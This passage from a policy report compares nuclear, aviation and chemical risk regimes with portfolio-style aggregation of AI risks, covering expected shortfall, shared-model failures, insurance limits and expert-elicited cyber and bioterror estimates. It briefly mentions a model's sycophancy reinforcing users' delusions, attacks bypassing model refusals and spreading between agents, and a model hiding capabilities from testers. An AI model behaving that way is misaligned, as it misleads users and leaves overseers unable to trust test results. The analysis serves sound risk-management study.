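Analysts draw the curve by plotting the figures in the fourth column against the number of deaths, N, usually on logarithmic scales because both vary so widely. They then compare the curve with a limit line. Dutch authorities long used a guideline of 0.001/N² a year for such sites, starting at ten deaths, so the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

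At this site, explosions and gas clouds together are rare enough to meet the guideline for accidents that kill ten people, but the gas cloud is ten times too frequent to meet the limit for accidents that kill 100. The fire would kill an average of 200 people per million years, twice as many as the gas cloud, but the guideline doesn't cover it. The Dutch chose to treat one large disaster as much worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total.

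In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive instead suggested that an accident with at least 50 deaths was intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, or 200 times per million years. The invented site's risk would be 1/200 of that limit, but a British operator would still have to reduce the risk further as far as was reasonably practicable. Neither country's figure includes injuries or a poisoned river, so a regulator that uses an F-N curve still needs other rules for those harms.

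### What the industries leave to politics

None of these methods can settle whether a country should have nuclear power, which in the US is a decision for elected politicians. A single US agency both promoted and regulated nuclear energy until Congress separated the two tasks in 1974. The NRC now describes its only mission as protecting the public and the environment "if nuclear energy is used".

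Voters or legislators sometimes decide whether a country uses nuclear power. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians narrowly voted against opening a completed reactor at Zwentendorf. Germany's parliament voted in 2011 to give up nuclear power, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. Such decisions involve the cost of electricity, waste disposal and public trust in the industry, which calculations of core damage cannot include.

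In aviation and chemicals, too, the safety rules cover only part of the harm to society. Annex 16 limits the noise of each aircraft, but a government decides whether an airport gets another runway. The Seveso rules let residents object to a plant's location, but not to the economy's dependence on its products. If automation puts half of a plant's staff out of work, neither the Seveso inspector nor the nuclear regulator has to count their lost wages as a risk, so these regimes would not cover job losses from AI either.

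### How separate the regimes are

All three industries have separate rules for accidents and deliberate attacks, so that part of the claim is largely right. But the boundaries vary by industry. The Seveso rules cover harm to people and the environment in one regime, while ICAO and the NRC's safety goals do not.

These industries sum some of their risks. Nuclear analysts add up accident sequences, and an F-N curve combines the risks of fires, explosions and gas leaks. These totals exclude sabotage and harms measured in other units.

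Even sabotage and accidents can share a measure of harm. Under its June 2026 proposal, the NRC would judge protection against sabotage by whether it prevents a release of radiation above dose values taken from its reactor licensing rules. The size of a release would count the same whether a broken pipe or a bomb caused it, but the NRC would still not estimate how likely sabotage is.

The claim is weakest on coordination. The United States had separate nuclear safety and security rules for decades before it adopted a specific duty to coordinate them. Under NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), before an operator changes its equipment, procedures or security, it must check whether the change could harm safety or security, tell the relevant staff about any conflict, and compensate for it. For example, if guards want to lock a corridor, the operator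 must check that staff can still reach a valve in an emergency.

This check deals with one change at a time and doesn't require the operator to calculate total risk or find the best balance between safety and security. It also comes late for most US reactors, whose builders did not plan for security in the original design. Designers of new reactors can consider safety and security from the start, for example by putting vital equipment where neither a flood nor an intruder could easily reach it.

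The 2026 proposal would replace the separate coordination rule with a shorter requirement inside the main security rule. It would also remove the minimum of ten armed responders and cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two. The NRC expects the whole package to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objected that owners could dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists.

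The proposal was apparently not yet final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the same presidential order. If the NRC adopts the proposal as written, some new reactors could be exempt from most of the main security rule. Their operators would have to show that the attackers in the design basis threat could not cause a release above the dose limits, even without guards or action by plant staff. Because the coordination duty would be part of that rule, those operators would apparently be exempt from the duty too.

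## The case for managing AI risks as a portfolio

Nuclear analysts add up the risks of accident sequences but leave out sabotage, and the US requirement to coordinate safety and security applies to one change at a time. Supporters of a portfolio approach would judge all the risks together as well as individually, as an investor judges both a whole portfolio and each share in it.

In AI risk management, "portfolio" can mean a view of all risks together, a mix of different safeguards, or a view across all the AI systems an organisation runs. An organisation can have one of these without the others. A bank might keep a complete list of its chatbots but never check whether one fault could affect them all.

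### Who proposes it

The view across systems has the clearest institutional backing, from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five accounting, auditing and finance associations. COSO's 2017 framework for enterprise risk management, which covers all the risks a company faces, has twenty principles. The fourteenth, "Develops Portfolio View", follows the principles on identifying risks, judging their severity, ranking them and responding to them.

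*Realize the Full Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Calagna, Cassidy and Park, 2021), guidance written for COSO, applies these principles to AI. It advises a company's chief risk officer and head of AI to report the risks of all its AI projects to the board as a single portfolio. The board can then compare the residual risk with the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take.

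A company can't produce such a report if it doesn't know which AI systems it runs. In a 2020 survey that Calagna and colleagues cite, only about 34% of companies using AI kept a formal inventory of it. The figure is probably out of date, but companies have far more AI to list now.

Like ISO 31000's definition of risk, COSO's portfolio view is based on a company's own objectives, so it counts harm to outsiders only indirectly. COSO's guidance also has no method for adding the risks together.

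Few writers on AI use the word "portfolio" when they propose considering all risks together. The EU Code of Practice requires companies to assess their total systemic risk but lets them choose the method. Touzet and colleagues want risk models to account for dependencies between events, which they think most published estimates neglect. The most detailed argument is in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity. They take the methods banks use for loans and adapt them to AI agents.

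The case for a portfolio therefore draws mostly on company-wide risk management and finance. It has four premises: risks that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in total, risks share causes, reducing one risk can raise another, and money and staff for safety are limited.

### Three risks under a limit of 1%

Suppose a developer accepts no more than a 1% chance per year of any one severe event. Its model might help criminals shut down a hospital network, its agents might bring down a payment system, and its coding tool might put the same flaw into thousands of companies' software. The developer estimates the chance of each at 0.8% a year, so each is within the limit.

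If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the events happens in a given year is 0.992 × 0.992 × 0.992, or 97.6%, so the chance of at least one is about 2.4%. The chance of all three is 0.008 × 0.008 × 0.008, about one in two million.

Now suppose that all three events have a single cause, such as a faulty update that makes the model worse at refusing harmful requests, staying within its permissions and avoiding errors in code. Then either all three happen or none does. The chance of at least one falls to 0.8%, or one in 125, but the chance of all three rises from one in two million to one in 125. Three teams that each assessed one risk would report the same figures as before, because the chance of each event hasn't changed.

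In practice, risks often share only some of their causes. If a shared cause that triggers all three events has a 0.4% chance of occurring, and each event also has a 0.4% chance of happening independently, the chance of each event is still about 0.8%. The chance of at least one event is then 1.6%, and the chance of all three is 0.4%.

A fault in a model can reach all its users at once. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found the model sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing some people's delusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show how one company's decision can affect all its customers.

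An attack can also worsen several risk factors at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions with a customer-service agent, 3% of them under attack. Attacks made harmful actions more likely, made the damage harder to repair and let it spread further. Multiplying the averages of these three factors, as if they were independent, gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the actual average in the simulation was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. The inputs are invented, so the size of the error means little for any real company, but multiplying averages will understate the loss whenever one event worsens all the factors together.

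A safeguard against one risk can also increase another. Strengthened cockpit doors kept hijackers out, but one also locked out a captain. A team responsible for only one risk may count such a change as a success even if the total risk has risen.

The premise about limited resources follows from the same arithmetic. In the example of partly shared causes, suppose the developer has the resources to remove either the shared cause or the separate cause of the hospital attack, but not both. Either measure cuts the risk of the hospital attack from 0.8% to 0.4%, so the hospital team would see no difference. But removing the shared cause also halves the other two risks and cuts the chance of all three events happening from 0.4% to about one in 16 million. Touzet and colleagues recommend using limited resources on the scenarios that contribute most to overall risk. The developer can't identify those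 scenarios from three separate reports.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Limiting the chance of at least one severe event would not be enough for the developer. Under a 2% limit, the three independent risks would exceed the limit and the three with a single cause would stay within it, even though the single cause is more likely to produce all three disasters together. The developer also needs to measure how large the losses could be in a bad year.

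Banks commonly use two measures for this. Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed in a set share of cases. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 95% level is $1 million, it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million that day. Value-at-risk doesn't show how much the bank could lose on the other 5% of days, which might be $2 million or $2 billion. Expected shortfall is the average loss over that worst 5%.

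The table applies both measures to the developer's three risks, at the 99% level and over a year. It assumes that each event would cost $1 billion. (People disagree about whether money can measure every harm from AI, but these three would have large financial costs.)

| | Independent | Partly shared cause | Single cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one event | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Chance of all three | 1 in 2 million | 0.4% | 0.8% |
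| Average loss per year | $24 million | $24 million | $24 million |
| Value-at-risk, 99% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $1.02 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |

The single cause looks safe by value-at-risk, which is zero at the 99% level because the developer loses nothing in 99.2% of years. Its expected shortfall is $2.4 billion, because 80% of the worst 1% of years bring a loss of $3 billion and the rest bring none. The average yearly loss is the same in all three columns, so it does not show the difference in risk.

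Adding separate value-at-risk figures can also understate the total risk. Each of the three risks has a value-at-risk of zero on its own, since each event happens in fewer than 1% of years. The sum is therefore zero, yet the value-at-risk of the three together is $1 billion if they are independent. Adding separate expected shortfalls never understates the total. Each risk alone has an expected shortfall of $0.8 billion, which makes $2.4 billion for the three. The true total is only $1.02 billion if the risks are independent, and finance specialists call the difference the benefit of diversification. There is no such benefit if the risks have a single cause, because the true total is then the full $2.4 billion.

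Nagaraj and Lee show that the choice of risk measure can change a decision. In their simulation, a company wants to keep an agent's losses below $2,500 per session at the 99% level. Without safeguards, value-at-risk is about $17,000 and expected shortfall about $166,000. As the company adds human review and better ways to undo mistakes, value-at-risk falls below the limit and the agent appears ready for use. Expected shortfall stays above the limit because a few sessions still end in an irreversible transfer of around $80,000.

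### Many agents on one model

The same reasoning applies to a company that runs many agents. If the agents are independent, running more of them makes the average loss more predictable, because in any period some do badly while most do not. But agents built on the same base model can all do badly at the same time.

In another simulation, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the reserve a company would need to cover an agent's recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A single agent required a reserve of $2,245. The reserve per agent fell to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 ran on the same model. The whole fleet would therefore need about $200,000 if the agents shared a model, compared with about $39,000 if they were independent. These figures are also illustrative.

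Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company should give agents on one base model no diversification benefit and add up their risks as if all of them would fail together. Their simulation doesn't quite support such a strict rule. The reserve of $782 is about a third of what a single agent needs, so the shared fleet did gain something from its size, because faults specific to each agent still average out even when faults in the model don't.

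Their mathematics treats shared faults and individual faults separately. Suppose a fault in the shared model has probability p each year and costs M per agent, while the agents' own faults cost an average of μ each. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall per agent at the 99% level approaches M × p ÷ 0.01 + μ, if p is at most 1%. With p at 0.5%, M at $10,000 and μ at $50, this comes to $5,050, although the average loss is only $100. This limit doesn't depend on the number of agents, so adding more can't lower it.

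Using several different models reduces this common exposure but may not eliminate it, because agents increasingly read and act on one another's output. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents copy their peers more under stress, they can fail together even when each runs a different model. A compromised agent may also spread an attack to others. Suppose each agent has random connections to an average of ten others, and an attack has an 8% chance of crossing each connection. One compromised agent then compromises 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the chance is 15%, the average is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of a large fleet. Testing each agent alone would not distinguish these two cases.

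Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by every agent does not guarantee a good overall result. They recommend judging the effects on the whole system. In one of their scenarios, AI trading agents make an electricity market unstable by following one another. COSO's portfolio view would help a company find such connections among its own agents, but not connections with other companies' agents.

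### Losses that insurers cannot spread

Insurers have a financial reason to notice connections between companies. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the customers rely on one model and a fault in it causes every claim, the insurer will usually pay nothing, but in about one year in 100 it will owe $1 billion. A premium of $10,000 per customer covers the expected claims in both cases, but the insurer would need far more capital to survive a bad year in the second.

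The market is already concentrated. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also describe dangers that would affect more than one supplier. A court ruling could widen liability for every company that uses agents, or attackers could find a trick that bypasses the refusals of all the leading models.

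Some features of the industry reduce the danger. Suppliers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, most developers of AI applications keep a backup from another supplier, and companies often repair flaws quickly. Attacks that could spread across the whole industry have so far appeared only in research, and none has caused a major loss. However, a backup helps most when a model goes offline, and less when the model has a fault that nobody has noticed.

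For now, insurers protect themselves by excluding large failures at model suppliers and by capping most AI cover at tens of millions of dollars. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public descriptions instead of the contracts. They found no product that covers the combined losses when one model's failure hits many insured companies. They think customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

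Insurers cover hurricanes even though, like faults in an AI model, they can strike many customers at once. Leung and colleagues point out that insurers can measure a hurricane's physical intensity and relate it to the damage. There is no such scale for a fault in a model. The lack of a scale also makes it hard to sell catastrophe bonds for these faults. Investors in such bonds lose money if a defined event occurs, and nobody has agreed on what the event should be. Leung and colleagues expect companies to spread their work across suppliers first and governments to step in last, if at all.

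The insurers' caution is good evidence that shared models create joint losses that a company-by-company assessment would miss. It also shows a limit of the portfolio approach, which can measure the total risk without making anyone able to bear it. No single company has much reason to reduce a danger that falls mostly on others. Nagaraj and Lee calculate that companies whose systems can infect one another will spend too little on prevention, and they see this as a reason for regulation. A regulator would first need to know how many agents depend on each model, and according to Trout and colleagues, nobody tracks this systematically.

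### Trading a catastrophe against small harms

Critics worry that a limit on total risk would let a developer make room for a catastrophic risk by reducing minor ones. Suppose the limit is an average loss of $60 million a year and fraud already accounts for all of it. The developer halves the fraud, then releases a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $30 billion catastrophe. That risk adds $30 million to the average, which brings the total back to $60 million, still within the limit.

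Expected shortfall would reveal this particular trade, because the catastrophe would occupy a tenth of the worst 1% of years and add roughly $3 billion to the figure. But a developer could still offset the risk of a catastrophe by reducing other risks enough. Nagaraj and Lee accept the criticism and argue that no single number can express an absolute prohibition, because it treats the prohibited harm as a large loss that can be offset. They would exclude some harms from the total and set limits on them that no improvement elsewhere could relax.

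### Averaging over time

A bank holds capital in reserve so that it can lose money in one year and earn it back over the next ten. This works because both the loss and the reserve are money. Nagaraj and Lee stress that an AI agent's worst actions may have no equivalent remedy, since nobody can recall stolen medical records once they are public. The good years before a permanent disaster do not compensate for it, and small yearly chances of one accumulate. An event with a 0.8% chance of occurring each year has a 33% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years.

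This objection defeats any version of the portfolio approach that relies on averages or reserves, but looking at risks together can still make the danger of an irreversible event clearer. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, a seemingly strict limit of one irreversible loss per 1,000 sessions permits 1,000 such losses a year at a million sessions a year. Human review alone would still leave about 660. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company should make the action that causes the loss impossible, for instance by never giving the agent authority to send money irrevocably.

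That conclusion depends partly on their main proof's assumption that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. Where a person must approve each transfer in advance, review can prevent some of the harm, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that this weakens their result.

### Missing data

The most practical objection to managing AI risks as a portfolio is that nobody has the figures it requires. Developers struggle to estimate the probability of a single severe event, and joint events are rarer still. Past attacks are a poor guide, as they are for reactor sabotage. Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating these figures as the central problem they leave unsolved. Insurers can't just wait for claims to accumulate. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, so loss records soon describe systems that few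 people still use.

Without enough data to calculate a precise total, the developer can still make a cautious estimate. If it knows only that each of its three risks has a 0.8% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one event must lie between 0.8% and 2.4%, and the chance of all three between zero and 0.8%. It can plan for the upper end of both ranges. It can also add the separate expected shortfalls and treat the sum as the total, since the true figure can't be higher. For the same reason, it is practical to give no diversification benefit to agents that run on the same model. This rule overstates the combined risk, but it errs on the side of caution when nobody knows how strongly the failures are connected.

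Companies can do some of this work without estimating probabilities. A company can list which of its products rely on the same model, cloud service or monitoring system, then run stress tests like the banks'. For example, it could assume that the model's refusals fail in every product on the same night, and work out who would notice, how quickly staff could shut the products down and what damage would already be done. Trout and colleagues find nuclear insurance encouraging because insurers in the 1970s rated plants with remarkable accuracy despite having few accidents to learn from. They credit this partly to engineers who inspected the plants. AI models change much faster than reactors, so inspectors would have to return far more often.

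None of these methods improves the original estimates. If the developer's 0.8% should have been 8%, the total will be wrong too, and a single figure in a report to the board may look more reliable than the guesses behind it.

### A limit for each risk and a limit on the total

These objections are reasons not to rely on a total alone. A developer could instead keep a separate limit for each risk and add a limit on the total. Nagaraj and Lee propose a version of this for fleets of agents. They limit the expected shortfall for each kind of harm and for the fleet as a whole, and set a fixed maximum probability for each kind of irreversible event. The fleet must stay within all these limits even under the worst attack that the company thinks an attacker has the resources to carry out.

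For the developer with three risks, the rules might limit each event to a 1% yearly chance and the total to an expected shortfall of $2 billion. All three cases in the earlier table meet the limit on each event. The independent risks and the partly shared risks also meet the limit on the total, with expected shortfalls of $1.02 billion and $1.8 billion. The risks with a single cause exceed it, at $2.4 billion. The developer could comply by cutting the chance of the shared fault from 0.8% to below 0.67%, or by separating the systems so that one fault no longer affects them all.

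The separate limits prevent the company from accepting a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for less fraud. The $30 billion event would have its own maximum probability, perhaps one in a million a year, however much the company reduced fraud. The company could still choose the cheapest combination of measures that met all the limits. Nagaraj and Lee's method also calculates how much the company would save by relaxing each limit slightly, so managers can see which limits cost the most to meet.

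One limit can make another redundant. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the limit on expected shortfall requires the company to block about 99% of a class of irreversible actions, while the fixed maximum probability would require only 90%. They warn that with other inputs, the fixed maximum could be the stricter limit. Keeping both is sensible when the inputs are this uncertain, because the fixed maximum still applies if the company has underestimated the losses from a catastrophe.

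Each limit also needs someone responsible for it. Nagaraj and Lee would make the finance department responsible for the limit on financial losses and the privacy office responsible for the limit on data leaks. Only the board or a company-wide risk committee could approve a trade-off between the two, and the board, its lawyers or a regulator would set the limits on irreversible harm. This arrangement would suit a company that bears most of the harm itself, but a regulator has the stronger claim to set the limits when the harm falls on the public.

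## Whether different harms can be measured on one scale

A limit on total risk requires a common unit for different harms. The developer with three risks could calculate an expected shortfall because each disaster in the example cost $1 billion, but a death, a privacy breach and a lost career have no set price. Dealing with the worst risks first, as NIST recommends, also requires a way to rank them. Developers who concentrate on a few catastrophes have less need for a common scale, because they can set a separate threshold for each danger.

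Governments already compare very different dangers. Touzet and colleagues point out that the UK's National Risk Register plots pandemics and cyberattacks on the same grid of likelihood and impact.

### Six levels of severity

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scale of this kind for AI. It builds on probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear analysts use to count the paths to a meltdown. AI's record of failures is too short to calculate precise probabilities, so assessors place each scenario in a broad band instead.

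The assessors find scenarios by working through a list of the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that feature alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from both skill at dangerous tasks and poor performance on useful ones. They then trace the steps from the feature to the harm.

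The severity of the harm has six levels. These are the minimum figures for three of the types of harm covered:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

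At the first three levels, one death counts the same as about $10 million in damage or 300 people out of work for a year. Two later entries don't fit these ratios and are probably misprints. The damage at level 4 should be about $400 billion, and level 5 lists 15,000 people out of work, which is fewer than level 3.

Likelihood has nine bands, most of them covering a tenfold range. A matrix combines likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is the part that the examples below use:

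| Chance during the period assessed | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

### A hospital attack and a loss of jobs

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a region's hospital computers, and delays in treatment kill 50 people. The assessors think there is an 80% chance that the model can find the necessary flaws. If it can, they think there is a 25% chance that criminals will get round its safeguards and attempt the attack within a year, and a 10% chance that an attempt will kill that many people. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 2%. Fifty deaths are severity level 2, which at a 2% chance gives a risk level of 5. Tests of the model provide evidence for the first estimate, and past ransomware attacks provide some for the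 other two.

Suppose businesses use the same model instead of hiring junior staff, and 10,000 people are out of work for at least a year as a result. This is also severity level 2. If the assessors put the chance at 20%, the risk level is 5, the same as for the hospital attack.

The tie depends on the exchange rate between deaths and lost work, so people who set different rates can rank the two risks differently without any new evidence. If someone thinks one death is as bad as 3,000 people losing a year's work, the job losses fall to severity 1 and risk level 4, below the attack. At a rate of ten people per death, they rise to severity 3 and risk level 7.

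The 20% estimate is also much weaker than the 2% estimate because it can't come from tests of the model. The assessors have to work out how many people would have lost their jobs anyway because of a recession or an older model. Hiring may decline gradually, so the threshold of 10,000 people for an "event" is arbitrary. The measure leaves out people who find worse-paid work.

Other societal harms have no unit. Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors "over-dependency on the system in a group of notable size" as an example of severity level 2, the same level as 20 deaths, but no calculation converts one into the other. The severity table has no row for discrimination or loss of privacy.

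### Ranking without adding

Even for deaths alone, each risk level covers too wide a range for levels to be added together. An event with a 90% chance of killing 600 people (540 deaths on average) gets risk level 5, while one with a 2% chance of killing 800 (16 deaths on average) gets level 6.

Wisakanto and colleagues show the highest level found in each area on their report card, rather than adding the levels together. They also sort the scenarios by the kind of breakdown each could contribute to, such as in public health, the economy or government. They think a single figure for a whole AI system would hide important information. They concede that another team might not reach exactly the same levels.

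Scales can also differ greatly in range. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example in which the highest of five severity scores starts at one death or $10 million in damage. Wisakanto and colleagues' lowest level starts at the same point. On the first scale, a fatal car crash and a pandemic would both score five. That might suit a company checking an ordinary product, but it would be useless for deciding which catastrophe to prevent first.

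### Asking experts about cyberattacks

Such a scale needs probabilities, which test scores do not provide. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain them by asking cybersecurity experts about one step of an attack. In their scenario, a criminal group sends deceptive emails to staff at a large US company, gets into its systems, installs malware and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group would succeed with the malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI.

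The experts considered five cybersecurity tasks from Cybench, which the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They gave an estimate, discussed it with their group and then revised it. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, not to produce agreement, so Murray and colleagues averaged the final estimates.

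The experts estimated that models available at the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

These figures come from very few people. Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts, but only seven answered every question in the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The answers also depended on the discussion group. On the fourth task, three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two who answered in the other group both said 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that isolated puzzles were a poor guide to the messy work of running real malware.

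If two estimates differ only in the probability of one step in an attack, their totals differ in the same proportion. Suppose a company faces 50 attacks a year, 30% of them get into its systems, 40% of those that get in and have working malware achieve their aim, and each success costs $20 million. If the malware works in 25% of the attacks that get in, the average damage is $30 million a year. At 33% it is about $40 million, and at 60% it is $72 million.

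A larger project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), had similar trouble recruiting experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. Because the project needed thousands of estimates, the researchers also told language models to answer as five kinds of expert. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

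### From a biology test to a death toll

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the whole path from an AI model's abilities to deaths in an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The estimate has six parts: the number of people with various levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. The evidence includes past attacks, a forecasting survey and interviews with biologists.

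Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of predicting events) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without this AI help | With it, and no new safeguards |
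|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each, and concludes that the AI help would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The reviewers' central estimates imply about 6,000 additional deaths. At the same value per death, the total would be about $50 billion, half the amount Righetti treats as meeting that definition.

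The two sets of estimates also lead to different risk levels on Wisakanto and colleagues' scale. Righetti's central figure for an epidemic is 2.5 million deaths, which is severity level 4. The increase in likelihood that Righetti estimates would raise the risk from level 6 to level 7, while the reviewers' estimate would leave it at level 6. The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti, but the remaining difference could determine whether a model crosses a limit. The uncertainty within each estimate is much larger than the difference between them.

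*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed such estimates. One problem is that most current risk models treat the steps of an attack as independent. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the true chance of success may be higher than the product of the separate estimates. Modelling these connections is laborious because ten parameters form 45 pairs.

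Risk models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so the participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the total risk. A developer can use a lower bound to help compare safeguards, but not to show that a risk is below a limit.

Simulated experts might make it affordable to cover more scenarios. Jackson and colleagues report promising results, with the simulated experts giving answers close to those of human experts, but warn that the method is circular because it relies on AI systems to judge the danger from similar systems. Their work did not cover job losses or biased algorithms, and neither did the two expert studies. The most detailed estimates therefore concern misuse, which was already the easiest kind of harm to express in deaths and dollars.

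### The risk a model adds

Both expert studies estimate marginal risk, which here means the increase over what attackers could do without AI. If malware works 25% of the time without AI and 33% of the time with a certain model, the model adds eight percentage points. This figure helps a developer decide whether to release the model, because attackers would have the 25% success rate anyway. Even without knowing how many attacks there are, the developer can also calculate that the model makes successful attacks about a third more common.

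The main objection is that each addition can be acceptable while the total keeps rising, as in the earlier example of eight releases. Using competitors' models as the baseline creates another problem. If five developers each release a model that raises the success rate to 45%, each can correctly argue that its own model adds nothing because criminals could use the other four. All five models pass, even though criminals succeed far more often than they did before the releases.

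A baseline fixed to a date would prevent both problems, but it becomes harder to measure over time. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks without AI to become scarce as attackers start to use AI in ways that leave no trace. Researchers may have to compare volunteers who have an AI model with volunteers who don't. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes further difficulties in biology, where conditions vary from place to place and laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to write down.

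Wisakanto and colleagues estimate absolute risk instead. This is more useful to a regulator because the public is exposed to the total risk, not just the latest addition. Marginal risk is least useful for societal harms such as job losses, because many similar products contribute to them and each developer's share may look small.

### Rights and exchange rates

Some harms may not be measurable on a common scale, however good the estimates become. The EU's AI Act defines risk as product-safety engineers do, by the likelihood and severity of harm, and requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that violations of rights cannot be expressed in terms of likelihood and severity.

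Discrimination is hard to measure on the same scale as financial loss. If a hiring tool rejects 50 qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, their lost wages might add up to less than the losses from an hour's outage at a payment company. A court would instead ask whether the applicants had suffered unlawful discrimination, and the employer could not defend itself by showing that the same software had prevented a larger loss from fraud.

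The reason for an action also matters in law. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The police may be allowed to search someone's messages in a murder inquiry but not to find out how that person votes. Both searches could cause the same loss of privacy, so a severity score would not distinguish them.

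Defenders of measurement can reply that courts put a price on violations when they award damages, and that a regulator with few inspectors has to decide which violations to investigate first. But damages compensate the victim without permitting the offender to repeat the violation. The objection is therefore convincing against adding rights violations to a total that savings elsewhere can offset. An analyst can still count them by measuring how often the hiring tool discriminates and how many people it affects.

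Even where conversion is possible, people disagree about who should set the rate. Wisakanto and colleagues, who built the tool, chose the rate in their table themselves, equating one death with about 300 people out of work for a year. A developer whose products threatened jobs more than lives would benefit from a rate that gave jobs less weight. Touzet and colleagues argue that a related question, how much risk to tolerate, should be left to democratic deliberation. The same reasoning applies to conversion rates, because they determine whose losses a safety budget will prevent first.

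### Limits without a common unit

A regulator can limit several harms without measuring them on one scale, as aviation authorities already do for noise and carbon dioxide. Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for eight kinds of AI risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, deception, toxic content, and social and economic disruption. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only dangerous capabilities. They widened it after workshop participants stressed the cumulative effects of AI in important areas of life.

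A limit on discrimination could use an existing legal measure. A US guideline from 1978 treated a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool selected 50% of applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio would be 0.6, below the limit of 0.8. For deception, a developer could limit the share of tests in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. That limit would have to be strict, because a model that deceives its testers makes the results for every other risk less reliable.

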